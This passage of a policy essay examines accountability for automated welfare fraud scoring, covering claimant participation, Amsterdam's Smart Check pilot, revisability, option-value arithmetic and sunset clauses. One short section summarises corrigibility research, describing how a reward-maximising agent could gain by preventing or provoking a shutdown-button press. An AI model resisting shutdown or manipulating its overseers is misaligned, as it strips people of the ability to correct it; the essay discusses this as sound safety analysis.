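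These reasons call for different participants. If the city wants knowledge, it should look for people who have seen a lot go wrong, such as a welfare lawyer who has handled 200 appeals or a claimant who lost her flat. They needn't be typical, and the city can stop recruiting when new people no longer mention new harms. But the lawyer has no special claim to judge the system, because it never scores her. A claimant whose money has always come on time may have little to report, but he has as much right to a say as the claimant who lost her flat.

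The reasons for including people in evaluation also differ in how much power they justify. If an office only lacks knowledge, it can learn what it needs by listening carefully to claimants. But if claimants have a right to judge the system, listening isn't enough, because officials could hear every complaint and change nothing.

There is good reason to deny claimants control over their own cases, because taxpayers don't choose how the tax office audits them and people suspected of fraud shouldn't design fraud checks. But this is a weaker reason to exclude claimants from setting the general rules, especially as nearly all of them are honest.

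### From a leaflet to a veto

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, ranked its forms on an eight-rung ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the two lowest rungs, officials only pretend to involve people, to manage them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, all of which Arnstein called tokenism. Placation means giving a few people seats on a committee whose advice officials can ignore. On the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens share decisions or make them. Arnstein thought participation without redistribution of power was an "empty and frustrating process" for the powerless.

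For the benefits office, four degrees of power matter most:

| Claimants can | What this looks like in the city | What the department can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Each claimant gets a letter about the scoring, and the city publishes error rates every year | Whatever it likes |
| Be consulted | A panel of claimants comments before launch and at each quarterly review | Thank the panel and carry on |
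| Set criteria | The panel and the department agree which harms to count and how many wrongful flags are too many | Run the system, but only within those limits |
| Block | Scoring can't start, or continue after a bad review, without the panel's consent | Ask the council to overrule the panel |

Setting criteria gives claimants more power than it might seem to, because they do it before anyone knows the results. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried something similar in *WeBuildAI* (2019), with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared possible destinations for donations, and the researchers built a model of each participant's priorities. Each model's output then counted as a vote on where a donation should go. The researchers reported that this distributed the food more fairly than before. But claimants and fraud investigators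 have more to disagree about than these participants, who all wanted the food to reach people who needed it.

### Three procedures

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) has published a detailed procedure for public bodies developing AI tools that summarise responses to public consultations. Most of the steps would also suit a benefits office. Before development begins, the institution sets up a team that includes technical staff, human rights experts and representatives of affected groups. The team meets people in accessible places, pays them for their time, and later tells them which of their suggestions it rejected and why. It then publishes the whole assessment. Senior managers have to agree at the start that the outcome may be to abandon the project.

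ECNL also wants periodic reassessment, in which the institution checks whether the harms it predicted have occurred, records those it didn't foresee, and consults the same communities again. ECNL sets no interval. It suggests a governing group that decides by consensus, in which civil society organisations can veto features that endanger human rights. The veto is real power, but organisations hold it, and a claimant may disagree with the charity that represents her.

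The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted a method for assessing AI systems, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. Assessors first examine the context in which people will use a system to find where it could threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They identify the affected groups, consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice, and decide how to involve those groups. Then they estimate how serious and how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could undo it. Finally, they plan how to prevent or repair the harms, and they repeat the assessment as circumstances change.

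In the invented city, HUDERIA would rank an eviction as a much more serious harm than a week's delay. But the method is voluntary, and it involves affected people mainly to help assessors learn about possible harms and check their findings. It therefore does much more to draw on affected people's knowledge than to meet their claim to judge.

Some American cities give the public a formal role in deciding whether a technology is used. Oakland's surveillance ordinance of 2018 resembles the Cambridge law that Green cites in his case for democratic review. A department that wants a surveillance technology writes a report on its effects and a policy for its use. A commission of residents, appointed by the mayor and councillors, discusses both in public and makes a recommendation before the city council votes. Every year after that, the department reports on how it used the technology, what it cost,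 what complaints it received and whether it worked. The council must then reconsider whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and if it decides they don't, the department must stop using the technology.

This annual decision is the best feature of the Oakland system, because it requires a department to justify the technology more than once. The commission can only advise, though, and its members need not belong to the groups that the police watch most. A surveillance law also might not cover a model used to administer benefits.

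### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam put many of these ideas into practice between 2019 and 2023, when it developed and tested Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project from its design to its end. The city had good reason to be careful, because in 2021 the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which authorities used an algorithm to find suspects and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

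Under the old process, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to replace the caseworkers' initial review with Smart Check, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

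The city chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices.

In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, members discussed the data, the bias analysis and the effects on caseworkers' jobs, then deliberated among themselves. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop. They considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to the lack of democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data in this way when only about 3 per cent of applications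 were fraudulent. The city reduced the number of inputs, dropped age and carried on, and the Participation Council stopped taking part.

Two months later, the city ran its first bias test. It applied the model to about a year of recent applications and had experts recheck those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

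Whether a model is biased depends on how bias is measured. In one set of results, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. If groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, narrowing one such gap can widen another. City officials chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Claimants might have chosen the same measure, but the choice was about who should bear which burden, and statisticians have no special authority to make it.

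The city then reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western nationals' past cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to those that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, became worse off by comparison. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children. A panel that included single parents might well have asked it to check.

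People who are only informed depend heavily on what officials choose to publish. City councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Residents could read claims in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's online Algorithm Register, that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally. These claims remained after an update in September 2025, long after the pilot had contradicted at least some of them.

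During the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations than the old process but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

There were too many investigations probably because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers used to flag only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

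According to the city's own, more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to reconcile with the reporters' findings, which used figures the city calculated for them. The claim that the bias analysis was inconclusive is easier to defend. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A gap of 22 per cent would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. Small numbers make errors slow to detect, as with the minority group in the invented city.

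In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

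Certainty that an algorithm will not discriminate is a very strict condition, and Amsterdam's caseworkers would have failed it too. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing algorithmic discrimination is almost impossible, and that people can only really establish it after it has happened.

### What participation changed and what testing changed

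Participation changed the model's inputs. It also raised the question of whether finding a small number of incorrect applications justified profiling everyone who applied. No bias test could settle this, because the question would remain even if the model were perfectly even-handed.

Testing affected the outcome more than the Participation Council's advice did. The city adjusted the model because of the first test, and the pilot's results gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, since it had already gone ahead once against the Council's advice.

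People who knew the test results well still wanted to continue the project, so the results alone did not end it. Groot Wassink had to defend the project to elected councillors, and he later said that some parties would rightly have criticised him for going on with a biased algorithm. The claimants' objections may also have contributed by making politicians more alert to discrimination, but it is hard to tell how much because de Zwart was making similar objections.

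Stopping Smart Check returned the first review to caseworkers, although the city's own test had found them biased. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates would rather have discussed the rising cost of living and the paperwork claimants have to file. An evaluation limited to whether to keep a new model does not cover these complaints.

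### Objections to giving claimants a say

Most claimants can't check a statistical model. An expert is much more likely than a committee of benefit recipients to find a fault like Smart Check's low threshold. The Algoritmeadviesraad, Rotterdam's advisory council on algorithms, consists of academic experts, which makes sense if its job is to find technical faults.

Many of the choices in an evaluation aren't technical, however, and some evidence suggests that ordinary people can make them sensibly. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two juries of 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing from experts and deliberating. For medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, the jurors preferred an accurate system to one that could explain its results. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations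 at least as much weight as accuracy. Most claimants will never get five days of teaching, so a panel would need training and probably a statistician who works for it rather than the department.

The people who join panels may also be atypical. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for it ever to support Smart Check. Professional representatives can also crowd out claimants. Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022) reported in *Rekenkamer kritisch* that Amsterdam's audit office had found that the city strikingly often consulted organisations instead of residents.

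If the city wants to learn from the panel's members, this matters little, because an angry claimant can be right about a harm. It matters more if the panel exercises power on behalf of other claimants. Choosing members by lot helps, but if a group makes up a tenth of claimants, a random panel of 12 has about a 28 per cent chance of including nobody from it. The city would have to reserve seats for such groups. Amsterdam now does something similar for claimants as a whole. The ordinance on the body that replaced the Participation Council sets a target for claimants or their organisations to hold at least six of up to 12 seats (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

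Poor people who serve on panels also do work that officials and consultants do for a salary. They should be paid, as ECNL recommends, and the fee shouldn't reduce their benefits. The cost is modest. Twelve claimants who each spent six hours on each of four quarterly reviews would work 288 hours a year, whereas the invented city's investigators spend about 1,500 hours on random checks in a single month.

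Delay is a more serious problem if claimants can block a system. A panel that vetoed a good model would leave some honest people facing investigations that the model would have prevented. But in Amsterdam the consultation took about six months of a project that lasted more than four years, and officials had worked for roughly two years before they presented the plan. An earlier consultation would have made the model easier to abandon, because the team would have put less work into it.

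The Amsterdam case best supports the objection that consultation can make it look as if participants approved a project when they didn't. The city's guidance for its staff, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". The council's main advice was to stop the project, but the city ran a live pilot a year later. The council also depended on the city for its existence, and the city abolished it in January 2024, before the final vote on Smart Check. The official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) says that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't link the abolition to Smart Check.

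Publishing a panel's advice in full, with the department's written reply, would make it harder to present an objection as support, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the advice. An absolute veto would give the panel too much power, because other residents also have an interest in how the city spends its money. A reasonable compromise is to let the panel suspend a system until the elected council has voted on it in public. In Amsterdam, such a rule would have brought Smart Check before the city council in spring 2022, about a year before the councillors heard of it.

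## Why accountability needs systems that can be revised

Amsterdam could stop Smart Check without much trouble because it was only a pilot, and the caseworkers who had always done the first review were still there. Suppose instead that a city has used its model for ten years, let most of its caseworkers go and redesigned its forms to suit the software. The council might vote unanimously to end the scoring and then find that nobody can process the claims without it.

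That city would lack revisability, the practical ability of a body with authority to change, suspend or withdraw a deployed system in time and at a bearable cost. The city's IT staff may know how to switch the model off but have no authority to do so. The council has the authority, but it lacks the ability if only the company can change the threshold. A change that has to wait until the contract ends in three years comes too late for most of the people it would help. How much cost is bearable depends on the fault. The city should be willing to spend far more to stop withholding honest people's rent money than to fix the wording of a letter.

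This is a working definition, because the term has no settled technical meaning. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on controlling the outputs of language models, applies the term to the rules that people set for a model. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, comes closer to the meaning used here with two other terms. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence of a problem can reach someone who must give a reasoned answer and has the power to act. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists after an institution has committed itself to a system.

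Tran distinguishes the two using a pair of imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order staff to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but nobody is obliged to consider evidence that the current one does harm. Neither hospital's system is revisable in the sense used here.

An organisation can easily believe, wrongly, that it could stop using a system. Tran treats a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate as weak evidence of this, and gives more weight to a tested transfer of the data, a funded plan for keeping the service running, and staff who still have the necessary skills. The invented city could test its own ability to stop by processing a week's claims without the scores.

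### Related terms

Reviewability concerns records. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software, begins before the decision and continues after it. An explanation of the model alone leaves out details such as who chose the threshold and what the caseworker did with the score. Good records of the whole process would let a council discover that an update in March caused wrongful refusals, but wouldn't let it remove the update. A city with a good exit clause and poor records can switch the model off but can't tell what needs fixing.

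Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, call an AI system contestable if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during design. One safeguard they found in the literature is to run each decision through a second automated system outside the organisation and send any disagreement to a person. Their definition is broad enough to overlap with revisability, but contestability often means only that an affected person can have a decision reconsidered. An office could then lose 300 appeals a year over the same fault in its model, treat each one as a separate mistake, and give each claimant her money while the model goes on scoring other people in the same way.

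Reversibility concerns effects on the world, such as an eviction, which the city can't undo by restoring an earlier model.

The word "corrigibility" has two meanings. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, applied it to decisions about technology. He considered a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage beyond what they can soon repair at low cost. Corrigibility in this sense is close to revisability, but it also depends on how much harm the mistake does before people correct it.

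In research on AI safety, corrigibility is a property of an AI agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a powerful agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They required it to do at least four things:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- refrain from manipulating or deceiving them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault
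- preserve their ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other agents

Suppose an agent picks whatever action earns the most points, and it expects 10 points for continuing its task and 2 for shutting down when someone presses a button. It then does better by preventing the press, if doing so loses it fewer than 8 points. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 50, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the reward at 10 removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

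A fraud model makes no plans, so it won't try to protect itself from being changed. If a capable agent could interfere with attempts to change it, however, it would be revisable only if it were also corrigible in this second sense. The people in charge would still need the contract, the money and a fallback, because an office that can't work without the agent can't realistically shut it down, even if the agent would comply.

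### The argument from accountability

The case for revisability can start from the definition of accountability:

1. Accountability includes consequences for what the forum finds.
2. A consequence that leaves a harmful system running does not correct it.
3. Correcting the system requires the practical ability to change or withdraw it.
4. So accountability for a system that stays in use requires revisability.

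As it stands, the argument has a gap, because Bovens counts a reprimand as a consequence even if it corrects nothing. Someone could accept the first three statements and still say that the council held the department to account, and that fixing the model is a separate matter.

Kun's view that accountability exists to improve future conduct offers one way to close the gap. He argues that people can't be protected from an agent whose actions are inscrutable and unchangeable. If he is right, holding someone to account for a system that nobody can change does not serve accountability's main purpose. But people also want accountability for other reasons. A claimant may want the department head to admit publicly that she was wrong, whatever happens to the model.

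One argument for revisable systems is that people can fairly be held accountable only for what they can understand and change. Suppose a department head buys a model that flags claimants, and it turns out to flag honest members of a minority group twice as often as other honest claimants. She can answer for buying it, but she retires with eight years left on the contract. Her successor didn't choose the model and cannot change or drop it. If the council asks him why the unfair flagging continues, he can truthfully say that he has no choice. The council can dismiss him, but he has done nothing to deserve it. The model may keep harming people for years after the last person who could fairly answer for it has left.

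If the new head can suspend the scoring on any working day, keeping it on becomes his decision. He has to know how the model is performing and defend his reasons for continuing. When a system can be revised, somebody is answerable for its continued use as well as for the original purchase.

The argument applies only to systems that stay in use. If a city uses a model once to allocate 200 new flats and then deletes it, there is no system left to revise. The people it treated unfairly need records, compensation and perhaps a fresh allocation.

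### Whether fines and dismissals are enough

An economist might object that nobody has to insist on revisability, because the owner of a faulty system will find a way to fix it if it costs them enough.

Suppose a regulator fines the city €40,000 for every month that the fault continues. If the repair costs €200,000, it pays for itself in five months, and the city will probably make it. If the only remedy is to leave a contract at a cost of €3 million, the city could pay the fine for more than six years before leaving became cheaper. The city's taxpayers, including the claimants, would pay for those fines. So the fine works well only if the system is already fairly easy to change.

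The objection is stronger if the threat of fines comes before the purchase. A city that expects fines will refuse a contract it can't leave, and vendors will have to offer better terms. This is a good reason to have fines, but the effect depends on officials foreseeing faults that may appear only years later, when many of those officials will have left. Requiring acceptable exit terms in every contract would be simpler.

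Dismissing the person responsible is a better remedy for bad human decisions than for bad automated ones. If a caseworker refuses claims from people with foreign names, dismissing her removes the cause of the refusals. When a model makes the decisions, dismissing the head of the department doesn't change the model. Gradient Institute's *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (2022) points out that automated systems work without pause and at a scale no person could match, so they fail in different ways from people. In the invented city, a rise in wrongful flags from 5 to 8 per cent affects about 600 more claims a month. If the council dismisses the head immediately but the contract rules out changes to the model for a year, about 7,200 more honest claims will be wrongly flagged in that time.

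Gradient Institute also lists the ability to reconfigure automated systems as one of their advantages. Training forty caseworkers out of a bad habit might take months, whereas a new threshold in software applies to the next claim. In principle, software should therefore make a benefits office easier to correct. A city loses this advantage, one of the better reasons to buy the software, if it signs a contract that restricts changes.

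Fines and compensation are still necessary for harm that has already happened, because revising the model does not help the people it wrongly refused.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people usually can't tell beforehand which systems will go wrong. This makes revisability more important. When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict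 the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time everyone knew about the harm, change had become very difficult.

A technology becomes harder to change mainly because other things come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. In the benefits office, this could happen through a series of sensible decisions, none of them intended to make the model irreplaceable. In the second year, the city leaves three caseworker posts empty because the model has reduced the workload. In the fourth, it redesigns the claim form to give the model better data. By the seventh, hardly anyone remembers how to choose claims for investigation without the model's scores.

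Collingridge advised people to keep other options open and choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to find and correct, rather than expect better forecasts to solve the problem. If nobody knows what correcting a mistake will cost, an option with low fixed costs is safer because people lose less money if they abandon it. He looked for warning signs of inflexibility, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and other cases.

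He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. For benefits, this would mean that cities choose their own models instead of sharing a national platform. An error in one city would not affect the others, and a city could see that its neighbour's system worked better. But the cities would lose the savings from a joint purchase and find it harder to pool their evaluation results, which helps most if they all use the same model. Small cities can check so few claims that these disadvantages may outweigh the advantages.

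Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite Collingridge often discuss the dilemma and neglect the rest of his work, including its politics. He thought that experts who were committed to a technology tended to shield it from criticism, and that learning by trial and error required interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A veto would give claimants more power than a panel that can only suspend a system until the council votes. But Genus and Stirling note that he didn't explain how to determine who is affected, or how to ensure that weaker groups have any influence.

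Croy's more basic objection is that flexibility costs money, and when a technology is new, nobody can calculate how much of it is worth buying. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The money would be wasted if mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial. And when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be the reasonable choice. He concludes that the case for corrigibility depends on some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied. He recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some are easy to correct.

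This is a good objection to making every technology flexible whatever the drawbacks. It has less force against making the systems a benefits office buys revisable, because they are not as new as the car was in 1908. Cities already know that fraud models can drift, treat groups unequally and perform worse than the vendor claimed. They can't predict which fault a particular model will have, but they can roughly estimate how likely a serious one is and how much harm it would do.

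### The value of keeping an option open

Economists developed a way to use such estimates when studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and its future costs and benefits are uncertain. Preserving the area now has an extra benefit, which they called quasi-option value, because people can still choose to develop it later, after learning more. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

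Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for two periods. If B is the uncertain net benefit of having a project in the second period, and not having it is worth 0, then

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. The first term is the expected result if people decide after learning what B is. The second is the expected result if they have to decide beforehand. The first can never be smaller than the second, because people who know B can avoid the project when it is harmful. Fisher stresses that the option is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something. If no new information arrives, there is no point in waiting.

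Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that this doesn't prove people should always wait, because an irreversible project can be so beneficial that starting immediately is right. But it is a mistake to work with averages as if nobody would ever learn more, because this makes the case for waiting look weaker than it is.

Fisher and Hanemann also discuss cases in which people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But researchers can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting any of it down, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were like this. AI systems are often more like the oil field, because tests before launch can miss faults that appear only in use, as the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model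 discovered. That supports launching on a small scale while keeping the ability to stop.

A city that adopts an AI system can often choose how hard that decision will be to reverse. It can pay more for a shorter contract, keep some caseworkers in practice and store its data in a form that other software can read. These measures may not always be worth the money, and Tran acknowledges that they reduce efficiency in the short term.

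### A worked example

Suppose the city is considering using a model for two one-year periods. Compared with the old process, the model has a 0.6 probability of doing 10 more units of good each year and a 0.4 probability of doing 12 more units of harm each year. The units combine money saved with harm to claimants. The city can't tell whether the model is good or bad until it has used it for a year.

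In any one year, the model's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If the city locks itself in for both years, the expected total is 2.4. That is above zero, so a city that looked only at averages might sign the contract.

Now suppose that for 3 extra units the city can get terms and a fallback that let it stop after the first year. The first year is still worth 1.2. In the second year, the city keeps the model if it is good and returns to the old process if it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The total is 7.2, or 4.2 after paying the 3 units. Before that cost, the ability to stop adds 4.8, which is the option value in Fisher's formula (6 − 1.2).

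The value of being able to stop depends on how reliably the evaluation detects a bad model. If it detects one only half the time, the city avoids the second year's loss only half the time. The ability to stop then adds 2.4 units instead of 4.8, which is less than the 3 units it costs.

| Choice | First year | Second year | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Locked in for two years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
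| Revisable, evaluation always detects a bad model | 1.2 | 6.0 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Revisable, evaluation detects half of bad models | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Revisable, no evaluation | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 | −0.6 |

In this example, revisability is worthwhile only if the evaluation detects a bad model more than 62.5 per cent of the time. A city that buys an exit clause but never checks its model would have done better to accept the lock-in, or even to keep the old process. Evaluation without the ability to stop doesn't help either, since the city would learn that the model was bad but have to keep using it for another year.

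The example rests on several assumptions, and changing some of them changes the answer:

- **False alarms.** The evaluation never condemns a good model. If it detected every bad model but also wrongly condemned a good one 30 per cent of the time, the lost benefits would reduce the gain from 4.8 to 3, which only just covers the cost.
- **Two years.** Over three years, even the weak evaluation would get a second chance to catch a bad model. The ability to stop would then add 6 units, and paying 3 for it would make sense. Revisability is worth more for systems that an organisation expects to keep for a long time.
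- **No drift.** A good model stays good and a bad one stays bad. If a good model could turn bad in a later year, one evaluation would not be enough.
- **No better test.** If a free test could identify a bad model before launch, the city should wait a year, run the test and use the model only if it passes. That would be worth 6, more than any row of the table.
- **One total for everyone.** The sum treats a unit of harm to claimants as equal to a unit of savings for taxpayers. A positive total can therefore hide a transfer from poor people to everyone else.

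The calculation also ignores discounting and assumes that the city acts on what it learns. In practice, nobody will know that the chance of a bad model is exactly 0.4. But a council can use even rough figures to judge whether an exit clause is clearly worth its price, clearly not worth it, or worth it only if the city can evaluate the model well enough.

### Objections to relying on revision

Revisability may encourage people to release systems too early. A company that can fix a model later has less reason to test it first, and ends up testing it on claimants. The example shows that this can happen even without carelessness. If the chance of a good model falls to 0.5, the first year has an expected value of −1, which is a net harm. But the second year is worth 5 to a city that can stop, and after the extra cost the total is still 1. A city that considered only the total would launch the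 model despite the harm it expected in the first year.

Keeping the first stage small is part of the answer. If the city tries the model on a tenth of claims, a bad model can do only about a tenth of the damage, though its faults will take longer to detect because there are fewer cases to check. The city should also compensate people whom the trial harms, since others benefit from what it learns. The model should have to pass a proper test before the trial starts. These measures don't fully remove the temptation to launch early, so an exit clause shouldn't count as evidence that a system is safe.

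People also rely on rules staying the same. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules which change too often fail as law, because nobody can plan by them. A claimant who has learned which documents the office requires will suffer if the requirements change every month. A software company will charge more if the city can leave at any time, and its staff may put less effort into a system that might be gone next year.

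How much weight stability deserves depends on the change. Most claimants don't plan their lives around a fraud threshold, and few would object if a revision wrongly flagged fewer of them. When a change imposes new demands, the city can announce it in advance and apply it only to new claims. But it would be wrong to delay an urgent suspension of the system for the sake of stability, because honest people whose payments have stopped were also relying on the rules.

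A revision can also make a system worse. After a scandal, a council may demand a quick fix for the fault the newspapers reported and create another that nobody is looking for. Amsterdam's correction for nationality, for example, left full-time parents worse off by comparison. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that revisability doesn't require people to accept every objection or assume that every change is an improvement. Tran similarly allows an institution to keep a system after a challenge if it documents its reasons and safeguards and can still change its decision. A new version should need the same evidence as the first, and the city should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

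The objection about permanent harm is the hardest to answer. Withdrawing a model limits how many people it harms, but it may do nothing for those it has already harmed. In the example, the first year's loss of 12 units remains even if the city stops the model on the last day of that year. If a bad model did 40 units of harm a year instead of 12, the ability to stop it would no longer be enough to justify a launch. The first year would be worth −10 and the second 6, for a total of −7 after the extra cost. With the other figures unchanged, a revisable launch is worthwhile only if a bad model would do less than 22.5 units of harm in its first year.

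Revisability is therefore a good safeguard against faults that do moderate damage to many people over a long time, but a poor one against a system that could kill someone or wrongly take a child from their family in its first week. Most of the protection against such harms has to come before launch, through testing, requiring a human decision in each case, or refusing to use the system. Adding up harms and benefits in a common unit is also less convincing in these cases, because no saving for taxpayers seems to make up for a wrongful death. Leo XIV's rule against entrusting irreversible decisions to machines is too broad for ordinary administration, but it fits these cases well.

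### Sunset clauses

Officials who have the power to withdraw a system may not use it. They are busy, the person who bought the system may not want to admit a mistake, and ending something usually takes more effort than leaving it alone. A sunset clause addresses this by setting a date on which permission to use the system expires unless the city council votes to continue.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI that authorities could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, after a change beyond the approved scope, or when the evidence behind the approval proved inaccurate. Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the same up-to-date record of a system's status. Revocation can happen on any day, so it suits emergencies, but somebody has to notice the problem and act. With a sunset clause, permission ends if nobody acts, so it would lapse if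 the council were evenly divided, while a revocable permission would continue.

Oakland's annual review of surveillance technology lies somewhere in between, because the council has to reconsider each technology, but the city stops using one only if the council decides against it.

Legislators have long used sunset clauses, and the results suggest some caution. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, it set several of them to expire at the end of 2005. It then renewed most of them, and kept extending some for years. Three lapsed in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on another extension, not because it had carefully judged that they were no longer needed. The expiry dates forced repeated debates and some changes to the law, but renewal still became the normal outcome.

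The date of the vote on an AI system should depend on how long it takes to collect evidence. The invented city needs 21 months of checks to detect a rise in wrongful flags from 5 to 8 per cent in the minority group, so a one-year clause would make the council vote before it could know whether the group was worse off. The council could choose a longer period or pay for more checks. A very long period is also a problem, because by the seventh year the office may be unable to work without the model, which would make the vote a formality.

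An expiry date can also do harm. If the council forgets to vote, or two parties use the vote to bargain over something else, the office could lose a good model and honest claimants would wait longer for their money. The council should therefore vote several months before the permission expires, with one short extension available if it needs more time. The department would have to present the error rates for each group, the number of successful appeals and the cost of returning to the old process.

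That cost also gives the vendor power. A company that knows the city has no alternative can raise its price before each renewal, and the council will probably pay. The vote is a real choice only if the city maintains its fallback between votes. It could process one week's claims each year without the scores, using caseworkers and random checks. The city would learn how many extra staff it would need without the scoring, and those caseworkers would stay in practice.

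## How automated decision systems have been withdrawn

Public bodies and companies have stopped using dozens of automated systems over the past decade, usually without a sunset clause forcing them to reconsider. Two groups of researchers have collected such cases. There are also long public records of how two welfare systems, one Australian and one Dutch, ended.

### Two collections of cases

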